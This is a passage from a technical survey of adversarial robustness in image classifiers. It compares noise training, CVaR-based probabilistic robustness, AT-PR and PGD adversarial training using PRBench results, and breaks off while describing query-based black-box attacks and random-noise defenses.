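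Wang and colleagues' statistically robust risk is the expected loss that noise training minimises. They compare the model's answer with the true label because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would score perfectly on the earlier measure. This risk is easier to estimate than the failure probability of one very robust image, because the least robust images contribute most of the total.

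Wang and colleagues also expect this objective to carry over better from training images to new ones. Their upper bound on the gap between training and test risk grows with the logarithm of the network's size, whereas the corresponding bound for adversarial risk grows with its square root. They cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that reached 97% adversarial accuracy on training images and 47% on test images. However, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, and Ford and colleagues found that noise training can have a large gap too. Wang and colleagues present their risk as a complement to adversarial risk and do not claim that minimising it produces adversarially robust networks.

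### Training on the worst share of the samples

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, tried to improve on the plain average. They reason that adversarial training loses accuracy because it gives rare, harmful changes the same importance as common ones. Their method lets the defender choose a tolerated failure share $\rho$, such as 0.01, and counts an image as a failure only if the model misclassifies more than that share of its random changes:

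$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{P_{\delta}\big(h(x+\delta)\neq y\big) > \rho\big\}\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

This count has no useful gradient for training, so Robey and colleagues use the loss instead. For each image, they find the smallest number $u$ such that the loss exceeds $u$ on at most a fraction $\rho$ of the changes. When $\rho = 0.01$, $u$ is roughly the 99th percentile of the loss. When $\rho = 0$, $u$ is the maximum loss, ignoring changes that have zero probability.

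Percentiles are also hard to minimise, because they respond only to losses near the cut-off. Robey and colleagues therefore use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction $\rho$ of outcomes. CVaR is the closest convex upper bound on the percentile.

Suppose ten random changes to an image produce nine losses of 0.1 and one of 5.0. The mean is 0.59 and the maximum is 5.0. With $\rho = 0.2$, CVaR averages the worst two losses, which gives $(5.0+0.1)/2 = 2.55$. The 80th percentile is only 0.1, because just one loss in ten exceeds that value and the defender tolerates two. CVaR is stricter than the percentile condition it replaces because it includes the one large loss in its average.

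There is no need to sort the losses, because CVaR is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha,\;0\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example, the expression reaches its minimum of $0.1 + (0.1\times4.9)/0.2 = 2.55$ at $\alpha = 0.1$.

1. For each image in the batch, draw $M$ random changes and compute the loss on each.
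2. Raise that image's threshold $\alpha$ if more than a share $\rho$ of the losses reach it, and lower it if fewer do. Repeat with new draws for a set number of rounds.
3. Update the model's weights to reduce the amounts by which losses exceed $\alpha$, divided by $\rho M$.

Losses below the threshold have no effect on the update. In the example, the loss of 5.0 has a weight of $1/(0.2\times10) = 0.5$, five times its weight in an ordinary average. The algorithm never computes a gradient with respect to the pixel values, so it includes no attack. Robey and colleagues report that it requires considerably less computation than adversarial training.

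They also prove that a classifier allowed a few failures can lose almost no accuracy in high dimensions. Their model has two classes with Gaussian data, a linear classifier, and changes drawn uniformly from an L2 ball. For any fixed $\rho$ between zero and one half, the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, but at $\rho = 0$ it does not shrink.

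The geometry behind this result also makes it less useful against an attacker. When random changes are drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 99% of them move the image less than about 0.021 towards a flat boundary. All but one in a million move it less than about 0.043, while the worst change moves it the full 0.5. A classifier that may fail on 1% of these changes can therefore place its boundary about 24 times closer to the image than one that must withstand every change. This classifier loses little accuracy because the changes it must withstand barely move the image towards the boundary.

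### When loss minimisation is enough

Tolerating some failures can also reduce the number of training examples needed. Robey and colleagues show that for any tolerance $\rho_0$ below one half, there is a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$. For the same family, learning with a tolerance between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$ needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does. The gap grows without limit as $\rho_0$ shrinks, but slowly, since the logarithm is only about 20 when $\rho_0$ is one in a million. Robey and colleagues prove only that such families exist, not that neural networks for photographs behave this way.

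Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, found families of classifiers for which the tolerance does not help. Their "lazy adversary" chooses a set of changes and a probability distribution over them, then draws one change at random instead of searching for the worst. Their results use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner with enough examples can find a nearly optimal classifier in the family by minimising the training error.

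This guarantee does not hold for Robey and colleagues' failure count. For every $\rho$ with $0 \le \rho < 1$, Raman and colleagues constructed a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of at most 1 that cannot be learned by any method restricted to choosing a classifier from it. Even when the family contains a perfect classifier, no number of examples is always enough to find a good one. The adversary in the proof uses only uniform noise in a norm ball.

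The difficulty comes from the sudden jump at $\rho$. In the construction, classifiers err on exactly a share $\rho$ of the changes around certain points, and an extra region of errors, however small, turns a success into a failure. Raman and colleagues proved that minimising the training loss works for every family with a finite VC dimension if the loss changes gradually with the error probability $P$. One such loss is

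$$\min\big(P/\rho,\;1\big),$$

which rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1 when the error probability equals $\rho$. This is also the CVaR of a loss that equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Replacing the failure count with CVaR therefore restores learnability, at least when the loss simply counts errors. The guaranteed number of examples grows roughly as $1/\rho^2$, so lowering the tolerance from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about 100.

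Raman and colleagues also showed that the original failure count is learnable against a stricter benchmark. A defender who wants a tolerance of $\rho$ can train for a smaller tolerance $\rho^*$ and do nearly as well as the best classifier at $\rho^*$. Minimising the worst-case loss on the training data instead gives a model that does nearly as well against any lazy adversary as the best classifier does against the worst changes. This does not require knowing the lazy adversary's distribution in advance. The guarantee may be weak, however, if every classifier in the family makes many errors in the worst case.

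A tolerance of 1% is also weak protection against an attacker who can draw more than once. If each independent draw has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 draws and a 99.3% chance in 500. To resist an attacker who can make $N$ random attempts and see which succeed, the defender needs a failure probability well below $1/N$.

### What random samples miss

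An attacker who searches is more dangerous still. Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255. They used uniform noise for the random changes and PGD for the attack. The table gives the percentage of test images that meet each criterion, except in the second column, which gives an average over 100 random changes per image.

| Training method | Accuracy without changes | Average accuracy under random changes | Images correct under at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
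|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |

CVaR training worked as intended. It lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point, and the share of images classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes was six points higher than with adversarial training. Noise training barely improved on ordinary training by this measure. But PGD made the CVaR-trained model misclassify nearly every image, including at least 87% of test images that had passed the 99% criterion.

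The linear classifier with 3,072 equal-sized weights shows why. The worst change shifts its score by 96 standard deviations of the noise, but the worst 1% of random changes shift it by about 2.7 on average, so CVaR training with $\rho = 0.01$ optimizes against shifts that average about one thirty-sixth of the worst. Lowering $\rho$ and drawing more samples hardly helps, because even the worst of a million samples typically shifts the score by about five standard deviations. The probability that a random change shifts the score at least half as far as the worst change is below one in $10^{500}$.

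On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy against PGD was 26.03% for CVaR training, 5.23% for noise training and 94.45% for adversarial training. Robey and colleagues also found that smaller values of $\rho$ increased adversarial accuracy and reduced ordinary accuracy. Their objective approaches the worst case as $\rho$ falls to zero, but an algorithm that relies on a limited number of random samples cannot reach that limit.

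Sampling is poor at finding failures because each draw is independent of the last. Webb and colleagues' splitting method also starts from random changes, but it builds on those that came closest to causing a failure, so it can find failures with a probability of one in a billion. It needs only the model's scores, which some attackers who query the model can see.

### A norm that gives more weight to rare failures

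Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connected the two extremes with a family of norms. For a number $q \ge 1$, they raise the loss on each random change to the power $q$, average the results, and take the $q$-th root:

$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this norm is the expected loss under noise. As $q$ grows, the largest losses count for more, and the norm approaches the worst-case loss. For the ten losses in the earlier example, the value rises from 0.59 at $q=1$ to 1.58 at $q=2$, 3.97 at $q=10$ and 4.89 at $q=100$. This norm is unrelated to the L2 or L-infinity norm that measures the attacker's change.

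An extremely small region of failure can greatly raise a high norm while barely changing CVaR with a fixed tolerance. Suppose the loss is 5.0 on one random change in a billion and 0.1 on all others. CVaR with $\rho = 0.01$ is about 0.1000005, while the norm is 0.63 at $q=10$ and 4.06 at $q=100$. But a defender who estimated the norm from a thousand random samples would almost certainly see only losses of 0.1 and get 0.1 for every $q$.

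Rice and colleagues therefore draw each change with a probability density proportional to $L^t\mu$, where $\mu$ is the density of the original noise and $t$ rises in equal steps from 0 to $q$. At $t=0$ the samples are ordinary noise, and as $t$ increases they concentrate where the loss is high. They estimate the norm as the geometric mean of all the sampled losses, because the logarithm of the norm equals the average of $\log L$ over these distributions, with $t$ spread evenly between 0 and $q$.

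Rice and colleagues draw the samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each change as a moving particle. The gradient of the loss pushes the particle towards higher losses, random momentum keeps it from settling in one place, and it bounces back at the edge of the budget. The procedure resembles PGD with added randomness, and they report that it gives much better estimates than plain sampling.

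The search adds a lot of computation to training, because each estimate needs many samples and each sample takes several gradient steps. In Robey and colleagues' comparison, a CIFAR-10 network trained with this method had 85.07% ordinary accuracy but only 3.24% accuracy under PGD. It classified 74.76% of images correctly under at least 99% of random changes, a smaller share than the ordinary network did. Part of the problem may be that a defender has to choose $q$ by trial and error, because $q$, unlike a tolerated failure share, has no simple interpretation.

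### Attacks that improve the average

Adversarial training can improve probabilistic robustness (PR) even though it targets the worst case. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that "PR is free", meaning that strong adversarial training already produces good probabilistic robustness. Some researchers have therefore kept the attack in training but changed which failures it searches for.

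Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced AT-PR in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*. The method looks for the adversarial example at the centre of the largest region in which every input fools the model, and trains on it. Standard adversarial training looks for the change with the highest loss instead. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes AT-PR's target as the widest peak of the loss and the standard target as the tallest. A random change is more likely to land on a wide peak than on a tall, narrow one, so removing wide peaks should reduce the failure probability faster. On some images the widest peak is also the tallest, and both methods may then choose the same example.

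No one can compute the widest region exactly for a neural network, so AT-PR uses an approximate search. Zhang and colleagues report that AT-PR works more consistently across inputs than earlier methods and loses less performance on new data. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of computation, which the *PRBench* comparison also notes.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a probability distribution over attacks. They multiply two factors: a Gaussian distribution $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ that favours inputs $x'$ close to the original image, and a distribution $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$, proportional to $e^{c_2L(\theta,x',y)}$, that favours inputs with a high loss. The constant $c_2$ controls how strongly high losses count. To draw from the product, they use Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient while adding noise at every step. A model is harder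 to attack when the two distributions overlap less, and they prove the lower bound

$$\mathrm{PR} \ge 1 - \frac{\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}} - H(p_{\mathrm{dis}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{vic}})}{\gamma_*}.$$

PR is the probabilistic robustness under $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the distributions are, and $H$ is the entropy of $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$. $Z_{\mathrm{vic}}$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ add up to one, and $\gamma_*$ is the smallest value of $c_2L$ among inputs that fool the model.

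Writing out the divergence makes the bound much simpler. The entropy and $\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}}$ cancel, and the numerator becomes $c_2$ times the expected loss under noise. With the cross-entropy loss, an error means that the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It follows that

$$\mathrm{PR} \ge 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]}{\ln 2}.$$

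If the average loss is low, only a small share of changes can have a loss above 0.69. For the ten losses with a mean of 0.59, the bound guarantees a probabilistic robustness of only 0.15, although the model would be correct on nine of the ten changes.

If $\gamma_*$ is treated as a constant, as Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir do, maximising the bound is therefore the same as noise training. They sample changes from the attack distribution and weight each in proportion to $e^{-c_2L}$, which makes extreme samples count less. Their convergence theorem is consistent with this equivalence, because the weighted gradient approaches the gradient of the expected loss under noise as the number of samples per image grows.

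To save computing time, the practical algorithm departs from this theory by creating only one attacked version of each image and comparing weights across the whole batch. Large differences in weight would then make training concentrate on the easiest images, so the algorithm replaces $c_2$ with a small constant $\beta$ (suggested value 0.001). At that value, a sample with a loss of 5.0 receives only about 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of 0.1, so the result is close to ordinary adversarial training with a noisier attack.

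Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. At the largest noise scale they tested, probabilistic robustness was 80.62% for their method, 78.22% for AT-PR and 77.03% for adversarial training with PGD. Accuracy under PGD attacks was in the opposite order, at 32.53%, 40.58% and 45.80%. At the smallest noise scale, the three methods were within 0.3 percentage points on probabilistic robustness. The probabilistic robustness figures are often higher than the same model's ordinary accuracy, so they presumably exclude images the model misclassifies without noise.

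The contribution of the down-weighting is less clear. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, removing it lowered a larger network's probabilistic robustness from 67.12% to 63.98% but made almost no difference for ResNet-18. Adding the weights to ordinary PGD training helped the larger network and slightly harmed ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The weights may differ by less than one per cent, so some of these effects could be variation between training runs.

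The new method's advantage over other forms of adversarial training can also be small. MART, a variant that puts extra weight on misclassified images, reached 66.51% probabilistic robustness with the larger network on CIFAR-100, 0.6 points below the new method. Its accuracy under PGD was 24.67%, compared with 17.26% for the new method, but its ordinary accuracy was about seven points lower.

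## Noise training and adversarial training compared: protection, accuracy and computing cost

Adversarial training takes about ten times as long as noise training and produces a less accurate model. But that model withstands nearly half of the worst-case attacks on a standard test, while a noise-trained model withstands none. It also performs well on images with random noise, although its advantage there depends on how one counts the images that a model gets wrong even without noise.

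### How PRBench compares the methods

In *PRBench*, the most direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits and house numbers to CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet. They used ten network designs, from a four-layer network to a vision transformer with 307 million weights. The 13 training methods include ordinary training, six forms of adversarial training, noise training with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, CVaR training and AT-PR. Except on handwritten digits, the training budget was 8/255 per pixel value, and the standard adversarial method used ten PGD steps.

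The benchmark measures robustness in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Zhang and colleagues used PGD with 10 and 20 steps, AutoAttack, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to push the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one. For probabilistic robustness, they made 100 random changes to each image and recorded how often the model's answer stayed correct, using only images that the model classified correctly without noise. They also measured training time and the difference between each model's results on training and test images.

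The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which gives the time for one epoch (a single pass through the training images). The noise ranges apply to each pixel value, and 0.03 is 8/255 rounded.

| Training method | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, ±0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, ±0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
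|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 160 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |

As intended, noise training cut the failure rate under small random changes, from 2.36% to 0.88%. It lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and took no measurable extra time, but it gave no protection against AutoAttack.

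Adversarial training reduced the failure rate under random changes further, to 0.37%, although the network never trained on plain noise. The difference was much larger at ±0.12, about four times the range used in training. The adversarially trained network also did better under Gaussian and Laplace noise than the noise-trained networks, even those trained on the same type of noise. This may be because moving a decision boundary out of an attacker's reach usually moves it away in random directions too.

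The CVaR result shows that testing with PGD alone can greatly overstate a network's protection. The network kept 41.79% accuracy against ten PGD steps and 33.45% against twenty, but the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Robey and colleagues' own CVaR network kept less than 1% accuracy under PGD and was about four percentage points more accurate without attacks, so the two groups' training runs evidently produced quite different networks.

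### Images that a model gets wrong without noise

Adversarial training looks better on probabilistic robustness partly because the measure excludes images that the model misclassifies without noise. The adversarially trained network misclassifies about 16% of test images, compared with about 6% for the noise-trained one. The extra images it gets wrong are probably hard, so its robustness is measured on an easier set.

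Zhang and colleagues leave these images out because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. But someone who uses the model in noisy conditions needs to know how often it gives the right answer. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by accuracy gives the share of cases in which the model is correct both with and without noise. The next table shows this share for uniform noise, calculated from the *PRBench* figures for ResNet-18.

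| Training method | ±0.03 | ±0.08 | ±0.10 | ±0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At a noise level of ±0.03, the ordinary network is right more often than the adversarially trained one. Training on Gaussian noise gives at least as many correct answers as adversarial training at all four noise levels, and takes about a tenth of the time. When the test noise is also Gaussian, adversarial training gives more correct answers at the two highest levels. At 0.12, it gets 76.7% right, compared with 65.8% for training on Gaussian noise.

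The same difference in counting explains why *PRBench* disagrees with Robey and colleagues, who found that CVaR training kept more images correct under at least 99% of random changes than adversarial training did. *PRBench* reports 92.56% for CVaR and 98.01% for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Robey and colleagues' code, which included images misclassified from the start. Multiplying the *PRBench* figures by accuracy gives 83.2% for CVaR and 82.2% for adversarial training. This puts CVaR slightly ahead again, and the figure for adversarial training almost equals the 82.32% that Robey and colleagues measured. Uniform noise training reaches 89.4% on the same basis.

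Neither measure can detect rare failures, because both rest on only 100 draws per image.

### Larger networks and new images

Larger networks did not make noise training safer against worst-case attacks. The largest transformer in *PRBench*, which was pre-trained, reached 98.04% accuracy after noise training and 87.85% after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was zero after noise training and 43.05% after adversarial training. Against random noise, the larger network made noise training, which needs less computing, more attractive. With noise of ±0.12, the noise-trained transformer was correct both with and without noise in about 89% of cases, compared with 86% for the adversarially trained one.

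Noise training also carries over better to new images. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 25 percentage points more accurate under 20-step PGD on its training images than on test images. Its probabilistic robustness at ±0.03 was 11.4 points higher on training images, compared with 4.8 points for uniform noise training. (The noise-trained network's gap under PGD was almost zero, but only because it failed on both sets.)

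Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. As the weights change during training, the most damaging change to an image can switch abruptly from one place to another, so the gradient of the worst-case loss can jump. Their upper bound on the gap between training and test loss therefore contains an extra term for adversarial training. After $T$ updates on $n$ images, that term is

$$\frac{n\,\varphi\,\phi}{\psi\,(n-1)}\,T, \qquad \phi = 4\beta\gamma + 2L_\theta.$$

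Here $\gamma$ is the perturbation budget, $\varphi$ and $L_\theta$ limit how fast the loss and the model's output can change with the weights, and $\psi$ and $\beta$ limit how fast the corresponding slopes can change. For a fixed number of updates, the term grows with the budget and does not vanish as $n$ increases. The average over random changes has no such jumps, so the bound for noise training lacks the term. These are upper bounds, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

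### Is separate training for random noise worth the trouble?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that "PR (probabilistic robustness) is free", which they say may leave defenders with limited practical need for methods aimed specifically at it. They caution that the hypothesis describes a pattern in their current tests and does not make those methods obsolete. They also note that adversarial training still struggles to combine robustness, accuracy and good results on new images, and that AT-PR balances these better but takes a lot of computation.

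They would rather see researchers develop adversarial methods that serve both purposes, and give KL-PGD as an example. KL-PGD searches for the input change that most shifts the model's predicted probabilities, then trains the model on the changed input with the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, it reached 87.55% accuracy on unchanged images and 44.77% under AutoAttack, and training took 27 seconds per epoch. Compared with standard PGD training, its accuracy was 3.7 points higher on unchanged images but 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack.

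The hypothesis is convincing for a defender who needs adversarial training anyway, because the same training also makes the model behave well in noise. It is much weaker for a defender who expects only noise. Zhang and colleagues also combined their measures into one score, and adversarial methods ranked highest when every measure had equal weight. They acknowledge that accuracy might matter more for a consumer product and adversarial robustness more for a safety-critical system.

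### A claim that fixed noise is enough

If noise training could match adversarial training against a full-access attacker, most of this trade-off would disappear. Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021) claim something close to that in *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*. They made ten noisy copies of every training image at the start and kept them fixed throughout training, rather than drawing fresh noise each time. For CIFAR-10, they drew uniform noise of up to 16/255 per pixel value, twice the limit they later set on the attacker's changes.

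Five networks trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 91.56% accuracy without an attack. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, their average fell to 64.09% against a single gradient step, 46.41% against 20 PGD steps and 40.76% against 100. The best of the five kept 51.92% after 100 steps. The figures listed for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network are 87.30% without an attack and 45.05% after 100 steps. On house numbers, a network trained with 20 fixed copies per image kept 80.21% after 100 steps, compared with 47.50% for adversarial training.

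There are several signs that these attacks were too weak to support the claim.

- **The search had not finished.** On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell by almost six points between 20 and 100 steps, so more steps would probably have lowered it further. The adversarially trained network lost less than one point over the same range.
- **The five networks differed widely.** Their accuracy without an attack had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, but after 100 steps it was 11 points. Comparing the best of the five with other methods therefore exaggerates what a defender could expect.
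- **Stronger attackers did less damage.** On handwritten digits, 100 PGD steps with full access left accuracy at 99.49%, exactly where it was without an attack. A single step lowered it to 98.89%, and attacks copied from similar networks lowered it to 98.40%. An attacker with full access can do everything the weaker attackers did, so PGD must have missed errors that were there. The steps were long enough to cross the whole budget, which suggests that the gradient gave PGD little useful direction.

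Either AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack could have settled the question, but Chernyak and colleagues used neither. The CVaR network in *PRBench* shows how large the error can be. It scored 33% under PGD and zero under another attack.

Their own comparison with fresh noise raises another doubt, because it shows that the fixed copies' higher PGD scores did not come from a better approximation to the expected loss under noise. They present the copies as such an approximation and expect more copies to improve robustness further. In their tests, going from one copy to ten did raise accuracy after 100 PGD steps from 7.77% to 40.76%. But fresh noise approximates the expected loss far better, because the network sees new draws in every epoch, and a network trained that way on the same uniform noise kept only 4.23% accuracy.

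Chernyak and colleagues suggest that fixed copies help because they make the training loss vary less. The network may also have memorised the fixed copies and become so confident that its gradients were nearly zero, in which case PGD would fail even though the errors remained. They did not test this possibility.

Their results for transfer attacks are easier to trust because those attacks do not depend on the defended network's gradients. The networks kept 88.20% accuracy on images crafted with 100 PGD steps against an ordinary surrogate network, and 73.94% when the surrogate was adversarially trained. Accuracy fell to 65.23% when the surrogate was another network trained on fixed noise. The protection depends heavily on how closely the attacker's surrogate resembles the target.

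Even if the results of Chernyak and colleagues are taken at face value, their fixed-noise method would save no computing time over adversarial training. They point out that training on one more noisy copy takes about as much computation as one more PGD step.

### Where the computing time goes

An ordinary training update uses one forward and one backward pass through the network, and adding ten PGD steps raises that to eleven of each. The PGD steps must run one after another because each starts from the image the previous one produced. Random samples do not depend on each other, so a computer can process many at once.

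The times in *PRBench* are close to this estimate. Over the 100 epochs that Zhang and colleagues used, ResNet-18 takes about five minutes with ordinary or noise training and 50 minutes with adversarial training. The largest transformer takes 82 seconds per epoch with noise and 950 seconds with PGD, for totals of about 2.3 and 26 hours. AT-PR is slower still because it runs PGD five times for each image and then measures how far each result lies from the decision boundary.

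### Free and fast adversarial training

Two well-known shortcuts reduce the number of passes. The first, "free" adversarial training, uses each backward pass to update both the model and the attack, since a pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also provide the gradient for the pixel values with little extra computation. The defender repeats each batch of images several times so that the attack can build up, and goes through the dataset correspondingly fewer times. The drawback is that each attack step uses a gradient from slightly older weights.

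"Fast" adversarial training cuts PGD to a single step. The step starts from a random point within the budget and moves every pixel value by slightly more than the budget. The defender then pulls any value outside the budget back into it. This needs two pairs of passes per update, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, describe it as faster overall than free training, which combines poorly with other ways of speeding up training, such as low-precision arithmetic.

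The random start matters because a one-step attack from the original image always moves each pixel value up or down by the full budget, so it reaches only the corners of the permitted region. Early one-step training produced networks that withstood this attack but failed against attacks with several steps. Starting from random points gives the network a wider variety of attacks to learn from. Here random noise adds to the search for attacks, making a search that takes very little computing work much better.

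Fast training can still collapse suddenly. The loss surface around the training images may develop small bends that send a one-step attack in a harmless direction. The attack then causes few errors, while an attack with more steps still causes them easily. The defender can't detect this from the training loss, which stays low because training uses only the one-step attack. Schwinn and colleagues report that the method works only with certain step sizes, is sensitive to the network's design, and requires the defender to keep testing with PGD and stop training when robustness drops.

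However, PGD may not reveal every collapse. Schwinn and colleagues often found that networks from fast training withstood gradient-based attacks but not SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the model's outputs at random nearby points. They therefore judged each network by its lowest accuracy under either attack.

Their remedy uses more noise. They add uniform noise to the image and then take a step of the full budget from there without pulling the result back, so the training images can differ from the originals by up to twice the budget. They also add a first layer that learns how much Gaussian noise to apply to each input value, which disrupts the regular pattern of a one-step attack. According to Schwinn and colleagues, noisy one-step training performs about as well as PGD training in much less time, and adding the noise layer makes it better than PGD training. Because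 the layer also adds noise when the model makes predictions, they tested it with an attack that averages over the noise.

### Why accuracy falls

Using faster attacks in training reduces the computing time but not the loss of accuracy, which comes mainly from the weak clues that a robust model cannot use. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 numbers is an independent clue to the correct class, shifted towards it by 0.05 standard deviations. If a classifier adds up all the clues, the total is shifted towards the correct class by $0.05\sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8$ of its own standard deviations, and the classifier is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every number 0.1 standard deviations the other way reverses every clue, and accuracy falls to 0.3%.

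Now suppose that the image also contains one strong clue, which is right 85% of the time and too large for the attacker to change. The best classifier under attack uses only this clue, so its accuracy is 85% even when nobody attacks. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 standard deviations barely affects the sum of the weak clues, so a noise-trained model still uses all of them, which keeps it accurate but also lets an attacker defeat it.

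The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is less stark in real networks, but it is well documented. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with undefended ones and found that the robust models were substantially less accurate, even when both used the same network design. The exception was CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, where some robust models were about as accurate as the undefended reference. That budget permits much smaller changes than 8/255 per pixel value does, so a robust model can keep using more of the weak clues.

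More training data can also recover part of the lost accuracy. Chernyak and colleagues' comparison includes a method that added 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The resulting network reached 89.7% accuracy without an attack and 62.14% after 100 PGD steps, compared with 87.30% and 45.05% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The methods differed in other ways, so the extra images may not explain the whole gain.

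### What the strongest models achieve

Adversarial training has improved with larger networks and more data, as the RobustBench leaderboard shows. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, selected ten of the leaderboard's models for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The weakest, from 2020, used fast training and had 43.21% robust accuracy, slightly below the 46.34% that full PGD training achieved for ResNet-18 in *PRBench*. The strongest, from 2023, had 70.69%. *Auto-ART* calls that model state of the art, but the leaderboard may contain better ones.

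*VanillaBench* reports accuracy of only 27% to 64% under attack for its CIFAR-10 models, and 82% to 94% without attacks, so it evidently used a different selection of models or a different test. On ImageNet, RobustBench allows changes of 4/255 and lists a large transformer with 78.80% accuracy without attacks and 62.12% under AutoAttack. Extra data is not always necessary, since 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used none beyond the standard training set.

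On CIFAR-10, much of the improvement in robust accuracy has come from synthetic images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises research in which robust accuracy rose with network size and the number of generated training images. Better images also let developers reach the same robustness with less computation. Robust accuracy levels off at around 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

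## Attackers who can only query: adding noise to each answer

Attackers who can only send images and read scores must compare the scores of slightly different images. Random noise added each time the model answers makes these comparisons unreliable. A defender can add this noise to the input with one line of code and no training. The attacker can respond by making larger changes to the image or repeating queries, so the protection depends on how much harder this makes the attack.

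### Two ways to attack with scores

Let $f(x)$ be the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds once $f(x)$ falls below zero.

One method estimates the gradient of $f$. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, with one standard normal number for each pixel value, takes a small step of size $\mu$ and computes

$$g(x) = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

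The fraction is the slope along $u$. A single $g(x)$ is a poor estimate of the gradient, but the average over many directions approaches the gradient of a slightly blurred version of $f$. The attacker then moves the image against this average and pulls it back within the perturbation budget, as in PGD. Natural evolution strategies (NES) and ZO-signSGD work this way. The Bandit attack uses fewer queries by assuming that neighbouring pixels and successive steps have similar gradients.

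The other method is random search, which needs only the sign of the difference:

$$h(x) = f(x+\mu u)-f(x).$$

The attacker keeps the change if $h(x)$ is negative and otherwise tries another. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, tries square patches at random positions. SimBA tries directions from a fixed set. SignHunter flips the signs of the changes to find which way each pixel value should move.

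Both methods need few queries when the answers are exact. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that Square Attack failed on only 2% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Its successful attacks took 137 queries on average.

### How noise corrupts the comparison

Random Noise Defense, the method that Qin and colleagues studied, answers each query $x$ with the scores for $x+\nu v$. Here $v$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and $\nu$ sets its strength. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed the same mechanism under the name Small Noise Defense. The attacker now measures

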